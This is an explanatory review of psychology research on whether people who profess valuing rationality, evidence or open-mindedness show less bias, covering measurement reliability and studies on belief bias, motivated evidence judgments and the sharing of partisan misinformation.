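# Does professing a commitment to rationality predict less biased judgment?

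## What counts as professing rationality, and how is bias measured?

Psychologists use the word *bias* for an error of judgment that runs in a predictable direction. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the modern study of these errors in the 1970s, and researchers have since catalogued dozens. For example, people rely on the first number they hear, choose differently when the same odds are worded differently, and scrutinise arguments less when they like the conclusions. Most of this work described people on average, but individuals differ, and many say that they follow the evidence, keep an open mind or make fewer errors than their neighbours. Whether people who say such things judge with less bias is an empirical question. It matters to organisations that select people for their judgment, such as judges, forecasters or the staff who test and supervise AI systems, because asking candidates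 about their biases would be quicker and cheaper than testing for them.

### Four things a person may claim

The simplest way to profess rationality is to say that reason matters. Ståhl and Turner (2021), in *Epistemic values and the Big Five*, define epistemic rationality as the fit between a person's beliefs and the world, or the best available knowledge of it. Some people treat that fit as a personal standard. The Importance of Rationality Scale (IRS) measures this attitude with six statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 7 for agreement. One statement, from the online codebook *Importance of Rationality*, is "It is important to me personally to be a rational person." Others see rationality as a duty for everyone, an attitude measured by the Moralized Rationality Scale (MRS), which Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka introduced in *Moralized Rationality* (2016). One item is "Holding onto beliefs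 when there is substantial evidence against them is immoral."

Nearly everyone agrees with the personal version, so it does little to distinguish people who say they care about being rational from others. Ståhl and Turner surveyed 222 online workers, who averaged 5.7 out of 7 on the IRS and 4.2 on the MRS, and 345 students, who averaged 5.6 and 4.0.

Endorsing good habits of thought is a more specific claim. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) means looking for evidence against one's own view and revising the view when the evidence warrants it. An 11-item AOT scale, hosted by the UBC Sauder business school in Vancouver as *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, includes the statement "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against conclusions they favor." According to its description, the scale covers beliefs about how people should think and "is not a measure of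 thinking itself", so a respondent can agree with every item without ever looking for a counterargument.

Measures of intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong, also usually rely on self-report. A typical statement might be "I accept that I could be mistaken about things I feel sure of." This is somewhat awkward, since strong agreement is itself a claim to a virtue.

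Finally, a person may claim to be less biased than other people, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. On a questionnaire, respondents might read a description of the habit of judging a decision by its outcome, then rate how prone they are to it and how prone the average person is. The score is the difference between the two ratings. Any one respondent who claims to be less biased may be right, but no more than half of people can be less biased than most others.

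### Measuring bias by performance

To find out how people actually reason, researchers give them tasks. Some tasks have a correct answer. In others, the researcher varies something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the answer changes (Berthet, 2021, *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*).

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, the argument "All mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; therefore whales are mammals" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because many animals that breathe air are not mammals. Replacing whales with crocodiles leaves the logic unchanged but makes the conclusion obviously false. Someone who accepts the whale argument but rejects the crocodile one shows belief bias, while someone who accepts both is poor at logic.

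Framing is the effect of wording on people's choices. In the best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 lives. The gain version offers a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The loss version offers a choice between the certain death of 400 people and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. The options are the same, yet people tend to take the gamble more often in the loss version. Berthet had students rate their preference from 1 (definitely the sure option) to 6 (definitely the gamble) in both versions of several such problems, then subtracted the average for the gain versions from the average for the loss versions. Earlier researchers had used the absolute difference, which ignores direction and so makes careless respondents who answer at random look heavily biased.

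Anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary number on an estimate. To measure it, Berthet's study asked students to guess a quantity, such as the daily number of births in France. A computer then multiplied each student's guess by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8 to produce an anchor. The students decided whether the true figure was above or below the anchor, then guessed again. The score is the share of the distance from the first guess to the anchor that the second guess covers. For example, a student who guesses 2,000, sees an anchor of 3,000 and then guesses 2,300 scores 0.3.

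Myside bias is the tendency to seek or judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. It shows most clearly why a score needs a comparison. Suppose a supporter of gun control reads a study which concludes that gun control fails, and rates its method 3 out of 7. The low rating could reflect bias, a weak study, or a reader who marks everything harshly. To test for bias, the researcher needs the same reader to rate a second study with the same method and the opposite conclusion. If the reader gives that one a 6, the method cannot explain the difference. A reader who gives both studies a 3 is strict but treats the two conclusions equally.

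Even this comparison is an imperfect measure of bias, because someone with strong independent reasons to think that gun laws work has some reason to suspect a mistake in a study that finds otherwise. The gap in ratings reflects both that suspicion and motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want to be true.

The simplest way to run such a comparison is to give one version to half the sample and the other version to the rest. The difference between the two halves' answers shows the group's average bias, and researchers can check whether it is smaller among people who score high on, say, an AOT scale. Measuring one person's bias requires giving that person both versions, but they may then notice the trick and make their answers match. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a review of 108 studies, note that in experiments, biases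 do not reliably shrink when people see both versions.

### Correlation, reliability and noise

Researchers usually relate people's questionnaire scores to their bias scores with a correlation, written *r*. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the scores have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of variance the two measures have in common, so an *r* of 0.30 means 9% and an *r* of 0.50 means 25%. For anyone choosing people, it may be more useful to know how many of those in the top half on the questionnaire are also in the top half on the bias test. If both scores follow a bell curve, that share is about 60% when *r* is 0.30 and about 67% when it is 0.50, compared with 50% by chance.

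A low correlation can mean that two traits have little to do with each other. It can also mean that one of the measures is noisy. The relevant property is reliability, the consistency with which a measure ranks the same people when they take it again. In its simplest form:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that the tasks best suited to experiments can be much worse for ranking people. Experimenters prefer tasks in which nearly everyone shows about the same effect, because the group average is then easier to detect. But small differences between people also lower reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. Suppose two reaction-time tasks each have a measurement error with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. If people's true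 effects on one task have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, its reliability is 900 ÷ 1,125, or 0.80. If the standard deviation on the other is only 10 milliseconds, its reliability is 100 ÷ 325, or 0.31.

Hedge and colleagues gave seven classic tasks to three groups of students twice, about three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and slow down when the word names a different colour. A large replication project had reproduced the Stroop effect in every attempt, yet the effect's retest reliability in this study was only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. Reliabilities for the main effects across all seven tasks ranged from 0 to 0.82. The same students' answers to an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91.

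Most bias scores subtract one rating from another, which makes them less reliable than the ratings themselves. Subtraction removes what the two ratings share, including stable differences between readers, such as how severe they are in general, but leaves the errors in both. If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.70, have equal spread and correlate at 0.50, their difference has a reliability of (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. In one of Hedge and colleagues' tasks, the two reaction times had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, while the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40.

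Those were reaction-time tasks, and judgment tasks are often more reliable. Berthet and de Gardelle found that most published reliability estimates for bias scores exceeded the conventional standard of 0.70. They warn that selective publication may have inflated these estimates, since only 14 of the 78 studies that could have reported reliability did so. Their figures are for internal consistency, a common substitute for a retest. It reflects how similarly a task's items rank people.

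| Bias | What differs between versions | Internal consistency in Berthet and de Gardelle |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An arbitrary number | 0.48 to 0.77 |
| Belief bias | Whether the conclusion is believable | −0.15 to 0.82 |
| Framing | Gains or losses | 0.17 to 0.85 |
| Myside bias | Which side the evidence favours | No estimate |

The negative figure comes from a single four-item version of the belief-bias task; the other estimates for that bias are all 0.65 or higher. The missing estimate for myside bias is a more serious problem, because that is the bias professed open-mindedness should reduce most directly. The studies in the review measured it only with single items, so no such estimate could be calculated.

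Pooling one-off questions about many biases into a total score does not help much either. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) tried this with 13 biases and 1,279 respondents in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*. Berthet reports that the internal consistency of the totals was 0.37 for one version of the test and 0.23 for the other. Relying on single items is part of the problem, but different biases also correlate only weakly with one another, so "less biased" may have to mean less prone to a particular bias.

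How much can noise conceal? Charles Spearman worked out the answer early in the twentieth century:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, a bias task has a reliability of 0.40, and the traits behind them have a true correlation of 0.50, the observed correlation would be about 0.29. This is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (√0.34, or about 0.58). Shared variance would drop from 25% to under 9%, and even a perfect correlation between the traits would appear as only 0.58. Low reliability also shrinks differences between groups, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out, so comparing a club of self-described rationalists with everyone else has the same problem.

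The formula can also be run backwards to estimate what an observed correlation would be without measurement error. Ståhl and Turner observed a correlation of 0.36 between the IRS and the MRS among their students, where the scales had reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.64. Dividing 0.36 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives about 0.52, so valuing reason and moralising it remain distinct even after the correction. The correction always moves a correlation away from zero, and it carries the sampling error of every number that goes into it. Noise can explain why a correlation is only modest, but correcting for it does not make a negligible correlation strong. With the reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.40, an observed correlation of 0.10 corrects to only 0.17. Researchers can sometimes reduce the noise itself. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict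 tasks* reports redesigned tasks that ranked individuals reliably in under 100 trials each.

### Do self-reports match performance in general?

Psychologists use both questionnaires and tasks to study many traits besides rationality. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) collected results from large studies and meta-analyses on self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. Average correlations between questionnaire and task scores ranged from 0 to 0.20.

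They blame unreliable tasks for part of this, but some reliable tasks also disagreed with the questionnaires. Their other explanation is that the two methods measure different things. A questionnaire records people's impressions of how they usually behave in everyday life, while a task records what they do with unusual materials in a tightly controlled setting, typically while trying their best. Someone who is careful with a logic puzzle could still be careless in an argument over dinner, and a bias test would miss that carelessness.

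Later evidence favours this second explanation. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on risk preference from 579,114 people. Reliability averaged 0.61 for people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, and correlations between the different types of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Spearman's correction for unreliability would raise a correlation of 0.1 to about 0.26, which is still weak. If noise were the main cause of the low correlations, the more reliable measures should have agreed better with one another. But reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement, while whether two measures were of the same type explained 7.5%. The review *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reaches a similar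 conclusion about self-control.

Questionnaires can capture information about people's habits that short tasks miss. Huang, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Impulsivity is a stable, measurable, and predictive psychological trait*, gave 1,676 people ten questionnaires and ten tasks. Scores on the tasks barely correlated with each other, whereas a general factor that came mainly from the questionnaires predicted impulsive buying and similar habits. Those habits were also self-reported, which favors the questionnaires. Gilman, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Impulsivity-related predictors of adolescent substance use initiation*, studied 11,868 American adolescents and found that questionnaires were better than tasks at predicting who would start using alcohol, nicotine or other drugs, though neither predicted it well. Much of the advantage came from a checklist that parents fill in about their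 children.

Reports about the quality of one's own thinking are less trustworthy, because a person needs good self-knowledge to report accurately on their self-knowledge. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, had 179 people do a visual task and a set of reasoning puzzles. All of them rated their confidence after each answer on the visual task, and 87 also did so on the puzzles. About four weeks later they filled in a questionnaire with items such as "I tend to be accurate in my self-assessments." People who rated their self-monitoring higher were more confident on the visual task, but on several measures their confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The correlations ranged from about −0.15 on the visual task to −0.28 on the puzzles, and two more refined measures showed no relation. An earlier meta-analysis that Double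 cites found a small positive correlation of 0.22 across a wider range of methods, so the negative relation may not hold in other studies. If it does, unreliable tasks cannot explain it, because noise pulls a correlation towards zero rather than reversing it.

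## Are people who say they value reason and evidence less biased?

People who say they value reason tend to hold fewer beliefs that lack evidence. When Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka introduced the IRS and the MRS, they found that high scorers on either scale believed less in the supernatural and the paranormal. Cusimano and Lombrozo's 2021 review, *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, cites several similar results. But people who are good at reasoning problems also believe less in such things, and they may be the same people who value reason. Researchers have to measure both traits to find out whether valuing reason predicts fewer of these beliefs among people with the same reasoning ability.

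### Valuing reason and being good at it

Ståhl and van Prooijen (2017), in *Epistemic Rationality*, did this with 343 Americans from a crowdsourcing website. Participants filled in both scales and solved seven problems from two versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), in which the tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed in six paranormal claims, such as astrology and reincarnation, and nine conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing.

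Once the researchers took CRT and MRS scores into account, valuing rationality did not by itself predict paranormal or conspiracy belief. It did affect how strongly CRT scores predicted them. Among people one standard deviation above the average on the IRS, each additional standard deviation in CRT score went with 0.72 points less paranormal belief. Among people one standard deviation below the average, the figure was 0.16, which could easily be chance. For conspiracy theories, the two figures were 0.57 and 0.11. Ståhl and van Prooijen propose that people also need to want the truth, because they can use their reasoning skills to defend a favourite belief or not use them at all.

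A third measure fits that explanation less well. Participants also rated general suspicions, for example that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions. People who valued rationality more were *more* suspicious, by 0.26 points per standard deviation. Combining the published coefficients shows that valuing rationality was associated with almost no difference in suspicion among people one standard deviation above the average on the CRT, but with about half a point more suspicion among people one standard deviation below. Ståhl and van Prooijen suggest that low scorers who value rationality may be searching for the truth without the skills to find it.

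They repeated the study with 322 people from a different website. Valuing rationality again strengthened the link between CRT scores and disbelief in the paranormal. The pattern for conspiracy theories was in the same direction but too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.15), so that half of the original finding did not replicate. The second study also included short tests of vocabulary and numeracy. When the researchers analyzed these together with the CRT, general ability accounted for the paranormal result and the CRT no longer contributed. General ability therefore seems to have mattered, rather than a habit of checking one's first answer.

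But disbelief in ghosts doesn't show that a person is unbiased. Someone may believe in ghosts because their family did, without distorting any evidence, and a sceptic may have picked up scepticism the same way. Ståhl and van Prooijen acknowledge that their studies cannot show whether cognitively able people who value rationality are better at telling strong evidence from weak, or less prone to motivated reasoning.

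Belief bias is a more direct test. *Belief Bias*, a 2024 poster by Yilmaz and Ståhl, describes three studies that combined the IRS and the CRT with arguments like the one about whales in the previous section. Some arguments were neutral and others political. One political argument starts from the premises that all heterosexuals can have healthy marriages and that homosexuals are not heterosexuals, and concludes that homosexuals cannot have healthy marriages. The argument is invalid, but a liberal may reject it simply because they dislike the conclusion.

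The results differed between studies. In one, people showed belief bias, but neither the IRS nor the CRT predicted who showed less of it. In another, people who scored high on either measure showed less bias. With political arguments, liberals showed a clear bias, people with high CRT scores showed less, and valuing rationality again changed how much CRT scores mattered. Yilmaz and Ståhl conclude that analytic thinking and valuing rationality both reduce belief bias, especially on political topics. The poster reports p-values for these relationships, which indicate how surprising a result would be if there were no relationship, but not how strong the relationship is. Valuing rationality may well reduce belief bias a little, but three studies with conflicting results do not establish that it does.

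### Approving of other reasons for belief

The IRS does not measure what people would allow to settle a question of fact besides reason, and many people would allow a lot. In one experiment described in a review by Cusimano and Lombrozo, participants read about a newlywed whose evidence indicated a 70% chance that he would divorce. Participants judged him more justified in believing the chance was zero than in believing it was 70%.

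People also tend to excuse moral bias in their own reasoning. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked 122 adults about nine topics, such as whether God exists and whether people ultimately get what they deserve. Participants were more likely to hold a belief if they thought it was morally good, even after accounting for how much evidence they thought they had. A second survey, of 225 people and about other beliefs, gave the same result. Three further experiments gave people a moral reason to favour one conclusion. Those who reasoned in a biased way tended to recognise the moral influence and approve of it. They also attributed no more moral bias to other people than to themselves, so they did not show the usual bias blind spot.

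*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) summarises one of these experiments. Some participants read a scientific report that racial minorities leave smaller tips than white people, while others read a similar report without that conclusion. The first group rated the study as worse. They said they did so because it was disrespectful to consider such differences, and they thought this was an appropriate reason. Someone like that could still sincerely agree that it is important to be a rational person.

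In a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, Jettinghoff goes further by measuring what people think should guide belief and then testing them for bias. The questionnaire, the ethics of belief scale, has 16 statements that respondents rate from 0 ("Does not describe me") to 4 ("Describes me extremely well"). Four are about logic and evidence. The rest are about other reasons for believing something: that it is morally right, that one's friends or group believe it, or that it makes one feel happy or secure. The instructions limit the questions to claims that someone could prove right or wrong. This includes whether torture produces accurate information, but not whether torture is wrong. People find this distinction difficult. In the first survey, which had less clear instructions, about a third of otherwise careful respondents gave value judgments when asked for examples of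 factual beliefs.

Latent profile analysis, a statistical method, then grouped people by the pattern of their answers, and three patterns kept appearing. *Empiricists* rate evidence well above everything else. *Moralists* rate moral reasons about as highly as evidence but mostly reject social and emotional ones. *Indiscriminates* approve of evidence, morality and good feelings about equally, and are less opposed than the others to believing what their group believes.

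| Jettinghoff's sample | Participants | Empiricists | Moralists | Indiscriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 456 | 22% | 59% | 18% |
| Second survey | 207 | 13% | 60% | 27% |
| First feedback study | 1,262 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Second feedback study | 1,264 | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Survey matched to US population | 1,249 | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| First incarceration study | 1,185 | 19% | 38% | 43% |
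| Second incarceration study | 1,247 | 27% | 42% | 31% |

Empiricists are a minority in every sample, which is evidence against the common assumption in psychology that nearly everyone disapproves of motivated reasoning. The exact share of people in each group is unstable, though. Jettinghoff ran the analysis separately on each sample, so the boundaries between groups moved, and the same answers might make someone a Moralist in one study and an Empiricist in another.

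The name "Empiricist" is also slightly misleading. In the sample matched to the US population, Empiricists endorsed evidence and logic *less* strongly than the other two groups, and they scored below average on the IRS. People who approved more of any of the four kinds of reason, including believing what feels good, tended to score higher on the IRS. Empiricists stand out because they reject the alternatives to evidence, and the IRS has no items about those alternatives. An employer who hired the highest IRS scorers would therefore tend to pass over the people with the strictest stated standards.

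### Flattering and unflattering test results

Jettinghoff's first test of bias used false feedback. Participants were to take a test of a valuable skill, either emotional intelligence (naming the feeling in photographs of people's eyes) or analytic intelligence (visual puzzles). They first rated the skill on five questions, such as how useful and how annoying having it would be. After the test, they guessed how they had done compared with others. Jettinghoff then told them that they had scored 20 percentiles higher or lower than their guess, regardless of their real performance, and asked them to rate the skill again. Someone who rates emotional intelligence as less useful after learning of a poor score is showing a self-serving bias.

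On average, people's ratings changed slightly more favourably after good news than after bad. In the first study, ratings fell by 0.11 points on the scale from 0 to 4 after bad news and by 0.02 after good news. Nearly all of the difference came from Indiscriminates. Their ratings changed by about 0.26 points more favourably after good news than after bad, compared with 0.04 for Moralists and −0.04 for Empiricists, neither of which differed reliably from zero. (The group figures here are twice the slopes in the thesis, because Jettinghoff coded bad feedback as −1 and good feedback as +1.) In a second study, with predictions registered in advance, the difference was 0.16 for Indiscriminates and 0.04 for each of the other groups.

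This is the best evidence so far that people's stated standards for belief correspond to how they reason. Emotional and social motives are the most likely to distort people's judgments about their own test scores, and only people who approved of such motives showed the distortion. However, the evidence is not very strong. The first study included only about 126 Empiricists, too few to rule out a small bias among them. Jettinghoff calculated that the second study was too small to reliably detect a difference between groups of the size it found.

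When Jettinghoff reran the analysis using people's four separate scores instead of the three groups, how strongly they endorsed evidence and logic did not predict their bias in either study. Approval of social reasons predicted more bias in the first study, and approval of emotional reasons predicted more in the second.

### Deciding what counts as evidence

People can also protect a belief by changing their standard of evidence. Jettinghoff studied this in four experiments about gun bans and taxes on the wealthy, with 445, 336, 651 and 609 participants. Participants said whether a completely logical truth seeker would use each piece of information as evidence. Some items were strong, such as an economist's comparison of crime in several hundred cities, and others were weak, such as one person's experience, an opinion poll or a pastor's view. Participants said yes more often when an item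 supported the side they already favoured. In the third experiment, for example, the chance of a yes was 34% for items that supported their side and 17% for items that opposed it.

The items with weak evidence are more revealing. Good independent reasons for a belief can justify doubting a study that contradicts it. It is harder to justify dismissing the pastor's opinion when he disagrees and citing it when he agrees, because his opinion is almost no evidence either way about whether a tax helps the economy.

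For two further studies, Jettinghoff kept only weak items, chose a more morally charged topic and added the ethics of belief scale. Participants read official figures showing that Black Americans are more likely to be in prison than white Americans. They chose one of two explanations, either that Black Americans more often make bad decisions or that the justice system treats them unfairly. They then judged a poll and the opinions of a police officer, a teacher, a nurse and a pastor. Each of these five items had two versions, one supporting each explanation, and each participant saw some items on either side. The first study recruited equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and the second study's sample matched the US population by sex, party and education.

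Before the first study, Jettinghoff predicted that Empiricists would show the least bias, but they did not. Among participants as a whole, the odds of calling an item evidence were 4.04 times as high when it supported their explanation, and 7.93 times as high in the second study. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the thesis, the odds ratios for the separate groups are 2.56 for Empiricists, 2.41 for Moralists and 1.63 for Indiscriminates in the first study, and 2.95, 3.56 and 2.05 in the second.

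Those figures need a correction before anyone compares them with the overall ones. All three groups in the first study have ratios well below 4.04, yet together they make up the whole sample. The explanation is again the coding of −1 and +1, which means that the group figures cover only half the distance between an unwelcome item and a welcome one. Because odds ratios multiply, the full ratio is the square of the half:

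2.56² ≈ 6.6  2.41² ≈ 5.8  1.63² ≈ 2.7

The squares also agree with the thesis's direct comparisons between groups. Dividing 2.7 by 6.6 gives 0.41, exactly the ratio that Jettinghoff reports for Indiscriminates relative to Empiricists. With the figures from the feedback studies doubled in the same way, the two kinds of test look like this:

| Group | Self-serving change, first study | Self-serving change, second study | Odds ratio for welcome items, first study | Odds ratio for welcome items, second study |
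|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empiricists | −0.04 | 0.04 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Moralists | 0.04 | 0.04 | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| Indiscriminates | 0.26 | 0.16 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The order of the groups has reversed. If someone has a 10% chance of calling an unwelcome anecdote evidence, a ratio of 6.6 means a 42% chance for a welcome one, and a ratio of 2.7 means a 23% chance. Empiricists and Moralists did not differ reliably in either study. Both groups were clearly more biased than Indiscriminates in the first study. In the second, the difference between Moralists and Indiscriminates was clear, but the difference between Empiricists and Indiscriminates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

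Showing less bias doesn't mean that Indiscriminates reason better. They were less biased largely because they more readily accepted anecdotes and opinions that went against their views as evidence. A person who counts every pastor's opinion as evidence treats both sides equally but still has a poor standard of evidence. Empiricists applied a stricter standard, but mainly to anecdotes and opinions that supported the other side.

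In the second study, participants also rated, straight after judging the items, how far they had "remained completely rational and logical" and how far they should have. Neither rating predicted less bias and, if anything, higher ratings went with slightly more. People who approved of letting their moral values influence their decisions in the study did show more bias. Those who said they had done so also tended to show more, though that result was marginal. This fits Cusimano and Lombrozo's finding that people can often recognise a moral influence on their reasoning.

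These studies have a design problem. Participants who blamed individuals had agreed that crime is a choice and that criminals of any race are responsible for their decisions, but four of the five items on their side claimed that Black people are violent or impulsive by nature. A person can hold the first view and find the second repugnant, and Jettinghoff's analysis would then count an unwelcome item as a welcome one. This would make people who blamed individuals look less biased than they are, but it would distort the comparison between groups only if Indiscriminates were more likely than the other groups to choose that explanation. The three groups did not differ in political ideology in Jettinghoff's population-matched survey, which is some reassurance that they were not.

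The thesis is also unclear about whether the studies were large enough to compare the groups. Its main text says the first study was, but its appendix puts the chance of detecting a difference at 0% in both studies. That figure cannot be right, because a test at the usual 5% threshold gives a positive result about 5% of the time even when no difference exists.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

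Empiricists resisted bias about their test scores but not about prisons, possibly because of the moral stakes of the prison question. In both incarceration studies, participants who saw their explanation as a matter of moral principle showed more bias. Empiricists also gave moral reasons some weight in the first study, though much less than evidence. In the second, they approved of moral reasons more than Moralists did and nearly as much as they approved of evidence, so their bias there may not have violated their stated standards. But this explanation is incomplete, because Indiscriminates also approve of moral reasons and were the least biased, and general approval of moral reasons did not predict bias in either study. Moral conviction about the particular issue seems to matter more than general approval of moral reasons.

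Jettinghoff suggests that contrary evidence may be more threatening to people who think that beliefs must fit the evidence. If you believe something partly because it makes you happy, you can admit that a piece of evidence counts against it and carry on believing. An Empiricist who admits this is under pressure to change their mind, and so has more reason to deny that the item is evidence. In support of this idea, people in the first study who endorsed evidence and logic more strongly showed *more* bias. However, the relationship faded when Jettinghoff controlled for the other three scores, and it did not appear in the second study. Jettinghoff came up with the idea after seeing the results and proposes testing it by having participants read unwelcome scientific studies and rate how badly each would damage their belief if it were true. If the idea is right, Empiricists should report more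 damage, and that should explain why they reject more of the studies.

Some Indiscriminates may not have been reading carefully. Someone who agrees with every item will appear to approve of every reason for belief. If they also click "evidence" without much thought, they will respond similarly to welcome and unwelcome items. Online panels contain many such people, and Jettinghoff removed more than 500 of the 1,786 recruits to the second incarceration study, most of them for failing checks on attention and comprehension. Some careless respondents probably passed these checks. But carelessness would not explain the Indiscriminates' self-serving bias in the feedback studies, because random answers do not favour good news.

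The explanation that matters most for choosing people is that the bias was easier to notice in the feedback studies than in the incarceration studies. In the feedback studies, participants answered the same five questions twice, a few minutes apart, with a good or bad score in between. Anyone who wanted to be consistent, or to look consistent, could repeat their first answers. Regular members of survey panels, who may have taken part in thousands of studies, might also have guessed the purpose. In the incarceration studies, participants judged each item once and never saw its other version. To notice a bias, they would have had to imagine how they would treat the same police officer if he had said the opposite. On this account, valuing evidence helps people correct a bias mainly when they can notice it. No experiment has tested this by making the same bias easier or harder to spot, and the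 change of topic between the two sets of studies could explain the difference in results equally well.

Jettinghoff's earlier experiments on taxes offer some indirect support. Before reading any arguments, half of the participants sorted seven kinds of source into evidence and non-evidence, without knowing which side each source would take. Nearly all counted a large economic study as evidence, and about 39% counted one person's experience of looking for work after a tax change. After committing to a standard, these participants no longer showed a detectable preference for anecdotes and polls that supported their own side. The overall reduction in bias was clear in the first experiment and marginal in the second (p = 0.068). In both, people who had just agreed that economic studies are evidence still rejected some of them when the findings were unwelcome.

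## Can claiming to be rational go with worse judgment?

Jettinghoff's Empiricists were describing standards for their own beliefs. Some people also think it is morally wrong for others to ignore evidence, and the MRS measures this attitude. Similarly, a vegetarian who thinks it is wrong to eat animals may well object to what other people eat, unlike one who avoids meat for health reasons.

Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka ran eight studies to validate the MRS. In the first three, they found that it measured something distinct from how important people consider it to be rational themselves. In later studies, high scorers reacted more harshly to people who formed beliefs irrationally, and were more inclined to want them punished. They were also more willing to support a charity that fights pseudoscience and superstition. This concern with how other people think could make high scorers careful about facts,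 since they would look foolish breaking their own rule, or it could mainly make them keen to win arguments.

### Sharing hostile news

Antoine Marie and Michael Bang Petersen, who study political misinformation, suspected that claiming to be rational can go with worse judgment. *Moralizing rationality* (online 2024, print 2025) describes the usual view, held by thinkers from Socrates to Steven Pinker, that people who valued logic and evidence more would share fewer conspiracy theories and argue with less hostility. Marie and Petersen reasoned that people who want status in politics have a motive to attack their opponents, and that an attack is more persuasive when it seems to come from a love of truth. Such people might sincerely come to see themselves as defenders of reason.

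They surveyed 4,800 American Democrats and Republicans: 1,104 in September 2021, 2,571 in November 2021 and 1,125 in January 2024. They registered their predictions in advance for the second and third surveys. Participants filled in the MRS and other questionnaires, then saw headlines, each with a picture but no source. They rated from 0 to 5 how likely they would be to share each one on social media. Most headlines made one party's politicians or voters look malicious or incompetent. Some of these reported real events, while others were false, and the researchers had invented many of the false ones. The first two surveys also included true, neutral headlines about animal biology.

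People who moralised rationality more were more willing to share attacks on the other party. For each standard deviation higher on the MRS, willingness to share false headlines was 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10 standard deviations higher in the three surveys, after accounting for age, sex and education. For true headlines, which only the last two surveys included, the figures were 0.11 and 0.16. These relationships are small: if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, someone one standard deviation above average on the MRS would be only about 0.2 points more willing to share a false attack than an average person.

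Only the second survey measured belief as well as sharing. A random half of its participants rated each headline's accuracy instead of saying whether they would share it. The table gives its results in the same units, and most of the figures between −0.03 and 0.03 could be due to chance.

| Headline | Moralised rationality and sharing | Moralised rationality and belief | Intellectual humility and sharing | Intellectual humility and belief |
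|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, against the other party | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| True, against the other party | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| False, against own party | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| True, against own party | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| True and neutral | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

As the bottom row shows, moralising rationality predicted willingness to share a true headline about animals almost as well as it predicted willingness to share a false attack on the other party. In the third survey, it predicted sharing false attacks on one's own party (0.11) as well as false attacks on the other (0.10). Some of the relationship may therefore reflect a general willingness to post, or a habit of choosing high numbers on questionnaires. But partisanship probably played some part, because in the first two surveys the relationship was reliably stronger for false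 attacks on the other party than for false attacks on one's own.

The results for belief are more important here, because people can share a headline without believing it. Moralisers were no more likely than others to believe false attacks on the other party. They were slightly more likely to believe true attacks on it and true neutral news, and slightly less likely to believe false attacks on their own side. All three differences are tiny, but they are in the direction of accuracy. The third could reflect loyalty rather than good judgment, since moralisers were not more sceptical of false attacks on their opponents, although the difference between the results for the two kinds of false headline could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Marie and Petersen had not registered predictions about belief, so this part of the study is exploratory. Still, it gives no sign that moralisers are worse at telling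 true political news from false.

They may share more false stories because they share some they disbelieve, or because they don't consider whether a story is true before sharing it. Marie and Petersen cannot tell which, because no participant rated both whether they believed the stories and whether they would share them. The researchers also relied on what participants said they would do and did not observe any actual posts.

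### Status and humility

Marie and Petersen tested their explanation with two measures of status-seeking. The first was a questionnaire on moral grandstanding, the use of moral talk to raise one's own standing. One item was about voicing moral or political views to make opponents feel bad. The second measured willingness to take big risks for wealth or status, for example whether a person would like fame and power even if it might get them assassinated.

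Grandstanding predicted willingness to share false attacks on the other party much better than moralised rationality did, with coefficients of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.26 in the three surveys. Grandstanders also moralised rationality more. When the analysis included both status measures, the relationship between moralised rationality and willingness to share false attacks shrank by 54%, 66% and 90%. For true attacks, it shrank by 64% and 61%. In the third survey, the remaining coefficient for false attacks was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

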